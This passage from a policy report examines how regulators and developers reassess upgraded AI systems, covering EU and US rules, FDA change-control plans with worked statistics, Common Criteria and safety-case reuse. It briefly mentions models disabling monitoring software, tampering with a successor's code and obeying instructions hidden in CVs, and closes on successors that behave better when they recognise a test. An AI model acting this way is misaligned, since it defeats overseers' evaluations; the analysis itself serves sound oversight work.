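Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate version would go further than California or New York, whose transparency duties don't require developers to get a regulator's permission before a release. Its effect on successor models would depend on whether the power to block releases applied to upgrades as well as new models.

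### What a developer's framework can specify

The EU Code and the state laws both leave much to the developer's own framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on the Code and SB 53 to write a sample framework for a hypothetical company, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The sample gives examples of concrete triggers, though METR does not present it as ideal or as sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

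The hypothetical company runs lighter evaluations each time a model's effective compute doubles during development. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods, which the Commission's one-third rule fails to count. A tenfold increase in effective compute would trigger three of these evaluations. The company also evaluates the model after each phase of later training, before giving it new tools, and when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

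The company also evaluates a model before giving more of its teams access and before using it to run significant internal operations. A rule based only on release would leave a gap, because a model could do a lot of damage inside the company that built it, for example by tampering with the code for its successor.

METR's sample requires a full assessment before release and after material changes, and adopts the Code's six-month rule for the most capable models. It makes sense to use several kinds of trigger because each misses something. Compute is easy to count but stays the same when a model gets a new tool. Benchmarks can detect the tool's effect, but only if someone has written a suitable test. Reassessing at fixed intervals catches changes in the outside world that measuring the model would not reveal. The sample leaves a blank for the company to justify its chosen trigger points, and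 there is no obvious reason to reassess at every doubling of compute rather than, say, every 50% increase.

A framework must also settle who decides whether old results still hold. The Code requires providers to allocate responsibility for risk at every level of the company, but it does not assign this decision to a particular person. It describes one arrangement that it presumes to be adequate, in which the head of research or of product may be responsible for managing a model's risks, but the executive who supports and monitors the process must not also run research or product.

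A product chief under pressure to release could therefore decide that last spring's tests are still appropriate, while a risk officer merely observes. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, identifies the allocation of responsibilities as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification and offers a checklist. A company could avoid the conflict of interest by requiring the risk officer's signature whenever it reuses an old result.

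### An incremental release under these rules

Suppose that in January a provider sent the AI Office a full report on its best model. By April the provider has trained the same model further on programming tasks and wants to sell the result under a new version number.

A model that is better at programming is probably also better at hacking. If the gain is material, the provider must update its report and finish the underlying assessment before release. It would have to rerun the cyberattack tests and, because the scores have risen, would probably also need outside evaluators for those tests.

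The provider has a stronger case for reusing its conclusion about biological weapons. If the April version scores no higher than the January version on biology benchmarks, and nothing else suggests a greater risk, the provider can treat the April version as "similarly safe" for biological risk. But the Code groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, so the provider would need to compare the two versions on those too.

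Assessments of loss-of-control risk are harder to carry over to a new model, because a model that writes better code may also be better at working for long periods without supervision or at disabling the software that monitors it. The provider should also retest the model's refusals for every risk, including biological weapons, since fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards.

In California, the provider would check its own framework to see whether the April version is "substantially modified". So two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to publish a report.

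### Self-assessment and the cost of delay

Critics can fairly object that these rules let developers judge their own changes. A company that has spent heavily on a new version, and expects a competitor to release one next week, has a strong incentive to conclude that the differences are minor. Its engineers understand the model best, but they are also aware that their employer wants that conclusion.

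The usual objection to testing everything again is that it would delay safer versions. Under the Code, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. That is roughly half the time between releases for a company that releases a version every two months, although the company can run many tests in parallel and start some before training ends.

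This reply is weaker against the Code than against a rule that required full retesting every time. A version that only strengthens refusals doesn't undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable, so it doesn't by itself require an updated report. The delay mainly affects versions that also add capabilities, where there is a better reason to wait. Developers often combine stronger refusals and new capabilities in one release, and separating them takes work when both come from the same training. But a company that finds an urgent flaw can often tighten the filters around the old model while it tests the new one.

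The more serious problem is that some of these judgements are hard for regulators to see. A provider that relies on the "similarly safe" route must defend its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, but one that decides a change is not material doesn't have to send the office anything at the time. Likewise, in California and New York, if a developer decides that a version is not "substantially modified", no transparency report appears. Regulators therefore have to look for the cases in which developers judged their changes to be unimportant.

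The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and give the AI Office evidence of them on request. A stronger rule would require developers to file a short notice for every version they treat as a minor change, listing the main benchmark and refusal scores before and after. The notice would be hard to write without running the tests, but would take little time once they were done.

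## Changes approved in advance

A regulator that waits for developers to report material changes depends on their judgement of what is material. It can reduce this dependence by reviewing planned changes in advance. The developer describes the updates it expects to make, the tests they must pass and the limits they must stay within, and the regulator approves this plan together with the first version. Later versions that fit the plan need no new approval.

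The best-developed scheme of this kind is the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes therefore generally require a new submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI, the "predetermined change control plan", and in December 2022 Congress wrote it into law.

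### What a US plan contains

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary of the guidance, also mentions labelling rules and a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The FDA's December 2024 edition already included the flowchart and the three parts, and it describes each part at length.

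Under the 2024 edition, the list of modifications should be short, and each should be specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, to accept images from another make of scanner, or to adapt the device to a patient group for which it previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

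The second part, the modification protocol, has four components:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- **Retraining.** The manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in the data.
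- **Testing.** The protocol fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one.
- **Release.** The manufacturer explains how it will install the update, revise the label, tell users and monitor the results.

González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, point out that neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act makes clear what counts as better or worse performance. They want manufacturers to define this before approval, including what happens when a new version is better for some patients and worse for others.

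In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each contain one modification, and describes the benefits and risks. It then considers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. For instance, retraining the device and adding support for a new scanner might each be harmless, but retraining mostly on the new scanner's images could make the device less accurate on images from the old one.

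The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device. If the plan has faults that the manufacturer can't fix, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

### An imaging tool retrained every year

Suppose a manufacturer sells software that checks chest CT scans for pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs) and flags suspicious scans so that radiologists read them first. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model once a year on new scans, as long as the architecture, the type of scan and the purpose stay the same.

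Each year the manufacturer tests the retrained version on 1,000 fresh scans, 400 with an embolism and 600 without, and runs the older versions on the same scans. Under the plan, the retrained version must have a sensitivity (the share of embolisms it flags) of at least 88% and a specificity (the share of clot-free scans it leaves unflagged) of at least 85%. The manufacturer must also show that neither measure has fallen by 3 percentage points or more from the original version or the latest released one. To do so, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for each change, and the whole interval must lie above −3 percentage points.

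The interval depends on the scans that the two versions classify differently. If only the new version is right on g scans and only the old version is right on l scans, out of n in total, then

change = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

and the interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table gives invented results for two years, assuming for simplicity that older versions score the same on each year's scans.

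| | Original | First retrained version | Second retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Change from original, in points | | +2.0 (−0.6 to +4.6) | +4.0 (+1.3 to +6.7) |
| Specificity | 88% | 89% | 86% |
| Change from original, in points | | +1.0 (−0.9 to +2.9) | −2.0 (−4.3 to +0.3) |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The first retrained version passes, and the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA. The second is above both minimum scores but fails on specificity. It corrects 18 of the original's errors on clot-free scans but makes 30 new ones. The change in specificity is −12/600, or −2.0 points, with a standard error of √(48 − 0.24)/600, or about 1.15 points, so the true loss could be as large as 4.3 points. The second version also does worse than the first, which scored 89%.

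In this test, the second version found 16 more embolisms than the original but also raised 12 more false alarms. The plan doesn't allow that trade-off, though many radiologists would gladly accept it. The manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the existing version in use. It may run the test again only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of damaged files. If it still wants to release the new version, it can ask the FDA to authorise it separately.

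The plan also has to fix the number of test scans. With six times as many scans and the same proportions, the interval for the lost specificity would run from about −2.9 to −1.1, and the second version would pass the comparison with the original. If a manufacturer could keep adding scans until a version passed, the limit would not really constrain it. Reusing the same scans every year is also a problem, because engineers gradually learn which changes score well on them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will guard against this.

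The comparison with the original also stops small yearly losses from adding up unnoticed.

### When a change falls outside the plan

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks whether the plan lists the change and whether its engineers followed the protocol. If both are true, it documents the change and releases the update. The FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of such a change again, even when the manufacturer later submits an application for something else.

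If the plan doesn't list a change, the ordinary rules apply, and the change needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if test results are good. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the manufacturer retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the change still needs a new submission.

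A listed change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carried it out. In another example, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for patients with a particular condition, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The change then requires a new submission, even if the retrained model works well. A company that can choose its reference standard after seeing the data can choose one that favours its model.

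Departing from the plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law. Selling it is then illegal, and the FDA may seize the devices or seek an injunction. The manufacturer can't avoid this by rewriting the plan on its own, since the FDA expects to review nearly all changes to a plan. Without that review, the maker of the embolism tool could respond to a failed test by moving the limit from −3 to −5.

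### The EU exemption for predetermined changes

The AI Act excludes foreseen or planned changes from its definition of substantial modification. Article 43(4) also has a specific exemption for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

That exemption is for automatic learning, so it doesn't fit a system that engineers retrain once a year and install as a fixed version. A vendor that retrains its hiring tool by hand would have to rely on the general definition.

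This should be enough, because the definition applies to all high-risk systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues read the definition the same way. The legislators still had a reason to mention systems that learn in use separately in Article 43(4), because these systems change without anyone deciding to release an update. A lawyer who objected that this reading makes Article 43(4) redundant could be given that reason. The Commission's planned guidelines could easily remove the doubt.

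The US scheme avoids the question because the FDA's guidance expressly covers changes made by people, by software or by both. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after sale, manufacturers generally lock their AI devices once they are authorised. The EU's most explicit exemption therefore covers a kind of system that is rare among medical devices, and leaves locked devices to the general definition.

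The two regimes also differ in how much the developer has to write down. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of predetermined changes must be. Recital 128 does require the provider to have "assessed" the changes, but the provider can't test versions that don't exist yet. At the first assessment, it can examine only the procedure for making them and the limits they must meet. An EU provider that wants to rely on the exemption would be wise to write something close to an FDA protocol.

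Somebody has to judge whether the limits on changes approved in advance are strict enough. In the US, the FDA does this for medical devices before they go on sale. In the EU, a vendor of hiring software assesses its own plan for changes, so it could allow a ten-point fall in accuracy for older applicants without any outsider having to review that figure before the sale.

Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, under which an update may require a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* reports that the resulting costs often lead manufacturers to keep their models static after sale. The reform would introduce predetermined change plans, but only for changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when applying. The paper adds that manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate these changes.

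### How many devices have a plan

Few US manufacturers use the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had such a plan.

A preprint with newer data, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers devices listed up to April 2026. It found plans for 34 of the 870 radiology AI devices on the FDA's list. Many of the 870 must be older than the first plan, which the FDA authorised in the third quarter of 2023. Use is growing, since 22 of the 34 devices received clearance in 2025. Most of the planned changes were to retrain on new data, support more equipment, or optimise the algorithm.

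Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect barriers that nobody has identified. Uptake may also be low because many manufacturers don't intend to retrain their models. González and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. However, manufacturers may have avoided updates because each one used to require a new approval, so the figure doesn't show how many would retrain under a plan.

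Hospitals can't always find out what a plan allows. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the public summaries they examined reported all four elements they looked for: the list of modifications, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. In the radiology preprint, which used a stricter eight-point scale, the average score was 5. None of the public summaries it reviewed described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain this information, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the public summary. But a hospital that buys the embolism tool has a practical reason to know how far specificity may fall before the manufacturer must act.

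### Failures that nobody can list beforehand

Retraining suits a predetermined change plan because the task stays the same. Next year's embolism tool will take the same kind of scan and give the same kind of answer, and its only possible errors will still be missed clots and false alarms. The manufacturer can therefore choose the right performance measures years ahead.

If engineers continue training a model only on new cases, it can lose what it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They can't always add the old cases back in because, as González and colleagues note, data-protection rules may have made them unavailable. Because the failure is known, a plan can deal with it by requiring a test on each older type of scanner.

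Planning for a new architecture is harder but possible. In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve, a program that analyses chest CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, and the authorisation included a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the manufacturer developed under that plan. This version combines the original network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung-capacity measurement is missing, the program falls back on the original network.

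The study required sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and allowed a loss of less than 10 percentage points compared with the first version. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the second version passed, but the study doesn't show that it was better.

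Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The limits were also generous, since a loss of 10 points from 41% would mean missing almost a quarter of the cases that the first version found. In the 137 patients with the high-quality scans for which Fibresolve is intended, specificity was 84.5%, but the lower end of the interval was 76.0%, below the 80% limit. The first version's interval also extended below 80% in this group.

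Even so, the case shows that a plan can cover more than retraining. This was possible because both versions of Fibresolve give a yes-or-no result for the same question, and surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in almost 95% of the patients. The manufacturer could therefore replace half of the model and still know which errors to count. Whether a plan can work seems to depend more on how narrow the model's output is than on how much of the model changes.

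A general-purpose model can produce a wide range of outputs. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft radiology reports, and the manufacturer wants advance approval to install its successors. A new model might leave out a finding, confuse left and right, refer to an earlier scan that never took place, or follow an instruction hidden in a referral letter. The manufacturer can test only for errors that someone has thought of, and the impact assessment would have to describe the risks of a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. A plan that accepted any successor with equal or better test scores would protect patients only against the failures covered by the tests. Advance approval would be more feasible if the software limited the model to a fixed list of findings, because the manufacturer could then count errors much as it does for the embolism tool.

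Planning is difficult even when a company only fine-tunes the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to bound the effects of fine-tuning in advance, and they have the same doubt about most methods for editing or removing a model's knowledge.

The FDA's scheme partly answers this doubt because it doesn't require anyone to predict how retraining will turn out. The manufacturer of the embolism tool did not know that its second retrained version would raise more false alarms. It only had to test that version before release and discard it if it failed. For a fixed version with a narrow output, a limit on what the manufacturer may release can largely replace a limit on how the model may change.

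That answer is much weaker for systems that learn in use, the ones Article 43(4) exempts. If a system changes while people rely on it, nobody tests the new version first. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates, and a provider could have the software train a copy in the background and switch to it only after the copy passes automatic tests. But these tests need correct answers to compare with, and for embolisms those have to come from radiologists.

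An AI agent's behavior can drift without any training. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations is still the same model, because only its input has changed. But they accept that the system may have changed, and the high-risk rules cover the system. A recruitment agent that keeps notes on which candidates managers preferred could start ranking people differently even though no one has changed its model.

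Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. As of early 2026, they found no AI Office guidance on behaviour that changes while a system is running. The provider of the recruitment agent could make the drift traceable by logging every note the agent saves and regularly rerunning a fixed set of test applications. The provider could also decide in advance how far the rankings may move before the agent's memory has to be reset.

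## Reusing safety evidence from the old system

If a vendor makes a change that no plan covers, somebody has to review the old system's safety evidence and decide which parts still apply to the new one. Repeating every test would be slow, and some results wouldn't change, but a vendor that reused all the old results would be selling the new system based only on tests of the old one.

Engineers sort old evidence using a method called impact analysis, which depends on knowing what each piece of evidence was supposed to prove. This is explicit in a safety case but often missing from test reports.

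### Tracing a change to the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The vendor of a hiring tool might start by claiming that the tool is fit to rank applicants for shop jobs. Narrower claims support this one: the tool is about as accurate for older applicants as for younger ones, it ignores instructions hidden in CVs, and human reviewers notice when a shortlist looks wrong. Each narrower claim rests on evidence, such as a test report, and on assumptions, such as reviewers having five minutes for each shortlist.

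Suppose the vendor replaces the language model. It first lists every change, including unintended ones. For example, the new model can read images and needs a differently worded prompt. For each change, the vendor looks up the evidence that depended on the old arrangement and the claims that depended on that evidence. It then keeps each item, reruns the test, or replaces the item.

| Evidence | What it depends on | With the new model |
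|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how the tool stores CVs | Storage software | Keep |
| 1,000 CVs with expert ratings | The jobs and the applicants | Keep |
| Accuracy for each group of applicants | Model, prompt and test CVs | Rerun |
| Study of how often reviewers catch errors | Reviewers, and the errors they see | Rerun |
| Tests with instructions hidden in CVs | Model, filters and known attacks | Rerun, and add images |
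| Explanation of how the old model scores a CV | Old model | Replace |

If the vendor had changed only the storage software, it would redo the first item and could probably keep the rest.

The reviewer study is the easiest to reuse wrongly, because the reviewers are still the same people. It measured how well they caught the old model's errors. If the old model sometimes put obviously unqualified people at the top and the new one makes subtler errors, the reviewers may catch fewer of them. Readers of the safety case will see this dependency only if its writers recorded it.

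### Assurance continuity in Common Criteria

Computer security has a well-developed version of this method. Common Criteria is an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out what happens when a developer changes a certified product. National schemes have since moved to a newer edition of that document; for example, CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body, cites version 3.1, dated February 2024.

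Under the 2021 edition, a developer that wants to keep its certificate for a changed product sends an impact analysis report to the authority that certified the original. The developer identifies the certified version and its evidence, describes each change, and then checks in order whether the change has affected the design documents, user guidance, test documentation, vulnerability analysis and other evidence. The authority then decides whether the effect on assurance is minor or major.

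Minor changes go through "maintenance", in which the developer tests the changes itself. The authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's public listing and publishes a report on the changes. If the developer has changed how it builds or delivers the product, a laboratory checks those changes independently. Major changes require "re-evaluation", in which a laboratory examines the changed product but reuses any earlier results that still apply. The new version then gets its own certificate and becomes the baseline for later changes.

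CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report* gives an American example of a minor change. After customer feedback, the developer, ISC, added an option that lets a certified product accept requests signed with older algorithms such as SHA-1. ISC rated the effect as minor because the certified security functions stayed the same. Using the option takes the product out of its certified mode, so a buyer has to check the settings as well as the version number.

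CCDB judges a change by its effect on assurance, not by its size. At the standard's lowest assurance level, a change to the source code can therefore count as minor, because the original evidence didn't include the source code. A hiring vendor with a thin technical file would benefit in the same way, since fewer of its changes would affect the evidence that was assessed. Impact analysis is therefore reliable only if the first assessment was thorough.

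CCDB considers bug fixes unpredictable in their effects and allows them to be either minor or major changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amends the EU's Common Criteria scheme, is stricter about fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities, which it lists as an example of a major change. The patched version may then have to wait for a laboratory to evaluate it, the problem that led FedRAMP to relax its rules on encryption modules.

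The EU regulation's definitions also overlap. A minor change "does not adversely impact" the assurance in the certificate, and a major one "may adversely impact" it, so a risky change that turns out to be harmless fits both. The AI Act's use of "affects" and "may affect" creates the same problem. For certificates, at least, a certification body decides which definition applies, whereas a hiring vendor under the AI Act decides alone.

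Under Common Criteria, both CCDB and the EU regulation treat a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is large enough. In Japan's scheme, a developer that has used maintenance several times should check the product against the version originally certified as well as the most recent one, according to IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*. IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* states that maintenance does not extend a certificate's life, and CCDB generally allows maintenance for only two years after certification.

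A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers learn new methods, which maintenance doesn't cover. The certificate holder can request a "re-assessment", in which the laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis against current attacks. If the product fails, the holder keeps the certificate only by publishing the result, including the level of resistance the product reached. AI providers could use a similar procedure when someone discovers a new way around a model's safeguards, since old results for resistance to attack may be out of date even if the model is the same.

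### Why tracing is harder for a trained model

Impact analysis relies on someone being able to work out what a change affects. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, describes this as particularly difficult for AI. Even reordering the training data can significantly alter the model. Adelard therefore expects that any change to the training inputs will probably require complete revalidation.

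Testers of conventional software can often save work by testing mainly around boundary values. If a program treats applicants under 18 differently, they test ages 17 and 18 and can reasonably assume it handles 30 and 40 alike. Adelard warns that this reasoning may fail for AI, which can have defects far from any expected boundary. So a vendor that retrains a model to read foreign degrees better can't assume only CVs with foreign degrees need retesting.

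Changes outside the AI model can also make old evidence less relevant. For example, if a nuclear plant replaces a camera, the old test images may no longer represent the model's input. Adelard wants developers to consider during development whether they will be able to maintain the safety justification at all. It thinks this may be feasible only for systems that need very few updates and work in stable surroundings. Those conditions are hard to meet for products built on language models, because suppliers often replace the models. But a nuclear safety system also needs far stronger evidence than most office software.

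Developers may be able to reuse more safety evidence if the system's safety depends less on the model. Adelard recommends designing the whole system to tolerate the AI's failures, for instance by limiting its outputs. Suppose conventional software prevents a warehouse robot from exceeding a certain speed, whatever the model commands. The evidence that this limit works can still apply after the model is replaced.

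Evidence that a warehouse robot's speed limit is low enough may not carry over when the robot gets a new model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that individually reliable components can fail as a system because their assumptions don't match. It also points out that an emergency stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. If the new model lets the robot hand tools to people, engineers must reconsider both the speed limit and the emergency stop, even though neither has changed.

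### Safety cases that update themselves

A company that releases a new version every week can't easily rewrite its safety case by hand each time. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao proposes building the safety case into the software that developers use to test and release their products.

Each safety claim becomes a small data record that lists the property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions under which the result holds, and the evidence. The record also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested file, so nobody can attach an old result to a new model by mistake. Links between records show which claims depend on others. When a developer changes a file, the software follows these links, rechecks everything that depends on the file, and keeps the rest. If a result then falls below a limit in the company's safety policy, the software blocks the release.

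Zhao illustrates this with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a measured accuracy of 95%, and the developer adds 2,000 from a less reliable source with an accuracy of 80%. The software calculates the new accuracy without testing the combined collection:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is a fair estimate for the documents, but not for the chatbot's answers. If half of the users' questions lead to the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is 87.5%. Another of Zhao's rules gives a pair of models the lower of their two robustness scores, as a conservative choice, so models with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get 0.6 as a pair. Suppose each score is the share of attacks that the model withstands, and the pair succeeds only when both models do. If they fail on different attacks, the pair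 withstands only 40%, and the automatic rule has carried forward a score that is too high.

The example also covers monitoring after release. When the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, the software alerts the engineers and restores the previous version. This feature is useful for successor systems, provided the developer still has the predecessor and its safety evidence.

Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a large company. The saving would also depend on the kind of change. Replacing one document collection leaves many claims unaffected, but in a product built around a language model, most claims about behaviour depend on the model, so replacing it would mean rerunning most of the tests. The software would still be useful for identifying those tests. For judgements that can't be expressed as numbers,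 such as an ethical review, Zhao suggests requiring an expert's digital signature.

### How much a clean record proves

Some evidence consists of a long series of trials without a failure. Suppose the hiring vendor sends the old tool 3,000 CVs containing hidden instructions, and it ignores every one. If the tool really obeyed one such CV in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

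So the vendor can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one failure, the vendor would have needed about 4,700 trials to make the same claim.

The claim applies only to the tool tested, and only to CVs like the ones in the test. It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the vendor wrote 30 attacks and produced 100 slight variations of each, it has learned much less than it would have from 3,000 independent attacks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors don't need the independence assumption if they use a suitable statistical method.

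When the vendor replaces the model, it can't add 100 trials on the new version to 2,900 on the old one. A hundred failure-free trials alone support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%.

Still, it seems wasteful to ignore the old record completely if there are good reasons to think the successor is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much confidence in the new system the old record can justify, given that belief. Its typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown system with a new one that does the same job in the same surroundings. Regulators already use informal versions of the idea. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be "at least equivalent" in safety to the old one.

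Let p be the old system's known probability of failing when called on, and c the assessor's confidence that the successor is no worse. With probability c, the successor's failure probability is at most p. Otherwise the assessor knows nothing about it, and in the worst case it fails every time. The expected failure probability is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1

If p is 0.1% and the assessor is 90% confident, the worst case is about 10%, a hundred times the old rate. Even at 99% confidence, it is 1.1%.

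Those figures assume that nobody has tested the successor. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an earlier formula for the worst case after n failure-free tests. In the notation used here, it is

[c p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c) z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ]

where z is whichever failure probability above p makes the result largest. With p at 0.1%, it gives these worst-case expected failure probabilities:

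| Confidence that the successor is no worse | No tests | 30 tests passed | 300 tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 99.9% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A few tests help a lot because they quickly rule out a successor that fails all the time. A modest belief in the successor and a modest number of tests can therefore support each other, though neither helps much alone. The figures are averages over what the assessor considers possible, so they can't be compared directly with a 95% confidence limit. They also never fall below 0.1%, because believing that the successor is no worse gives no reason to think it is better.

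Littlewood and colleagues show that a less careful version of this approach is too optimistic, even though it sounds cautious. In this version, an assessor who is certain that the successor is at least as good as the predecessor starts with the same uncertainty about its reliability as they had about the predecessor's, then updates that estimate with new tests.

Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 1% of the time. If the assessor assumes the same about the successor and it passes 300 tests, its expected failure probability falls to about 0.05%. But the successor may instead be perfect whenever the old system was, and otherwise fail 0.3% of the time. Although it is then never worse than the old system, its expected failure probability after the same 300 passes is about 0.09%, because the tests would almost certainly expose a 1% failure rate but could easily miss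 a 0.3% one.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extended this work to confidence limits and more general claims of improvement. (This is Xingyu Zhao, not the Zhao who proposed the automated safety cases.)

Justifying c is the hard part for language models. An engineer who has fixed one known bug in a shutdown system can explain why the new version should be no worse. The vendor of a hiring tool has less basis for that claim, because its new model may be better at following instructions in general, including those hidden in a CV. A vendor that claimed 99% confidence because newer models are usually better would be guessing.

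### Better on average, worse for some people

Even a large test on the new version can be misleading if the vendor looks only at the average. Suppose accuracy on the 1,000 test CVs rises from 90% to 93%. Comparing the two versions case by case gives this result:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The new version corrects 70 old errors and introduces 40 new ones, so it makes 30 fewer errors overall. The formula for paired results in the embolism example gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 5 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. But the old version got 40 of the new version's 70 misclassified CVs right.

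Those 40 may not be spread evenly. Suppose 50 of the CVs list foreign degrees. The old version was right about 45 of them. The new one gets 15 of those 45 wrong and corrects 1 of the other 5, so it is right about 31. Accuracy for this group has dropped from 90% to 62%, but the overall figure hides the drop because accuracy for the other 950 has risen from 90% to almost 95%.

New errors can also be more dangerous than old ones because people have adapted to the old system. Experienced reviewers who know that the old tool undervalued career breaks check for that, but they have no such habit for foreign degrees. This is another reason to repeat the reviewer study.

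A rule against any new errors would block almost every update, including those that prevent many more errors than they cause. Having people read the 40 cases makes more sense. This would probably take a day, and it would show whether the cases have something in common, how much harm each could do, and whether some of the expert ratings were wrong.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the vendor should also run the old version twice and compare the results. If it changes from right to wrong on 15 CVs between two identical runs, many of the 40 apparent regressions may be due to chance. Distance measures such as CAPA can reduce the disagreement between two versions to one number, but they don't show which applicants have lost out.

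### When the successor recognises the test

All these comparisons are valid only if a test measures the same thing in both versions. It may not if the successor is better at recognising tests and behaves differently when it recognises one.

Suppose testers replay a scenario in which the old model misbehaved. The successor misbehaves less often, but it also mentions more often that the scenario looks like a test. Testers can't tell from the lower rate alone whether the successor is safer or behaves better partly because it recognises the test.

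For example, suppose the old model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and recognises the test in 20%, while the new one misbehaves in 4% and recognises the test in 60%. If neither ever misbehaves when it recognises a test, the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 80 runs where it doesn't recognise the test (12.5%), and the new one in 4 of every 40 (10%). The misbehaviour rate therefore falls by 60% across all runs, but by only 20% in the runs where the model doesn't recognise the test, which best resemble ordinary use.

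Testers can't simply apply this correction to real results. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility and ignore it. The scenarios a model recognises may also be the cruder ones, in which it would have behaved differently anyway.

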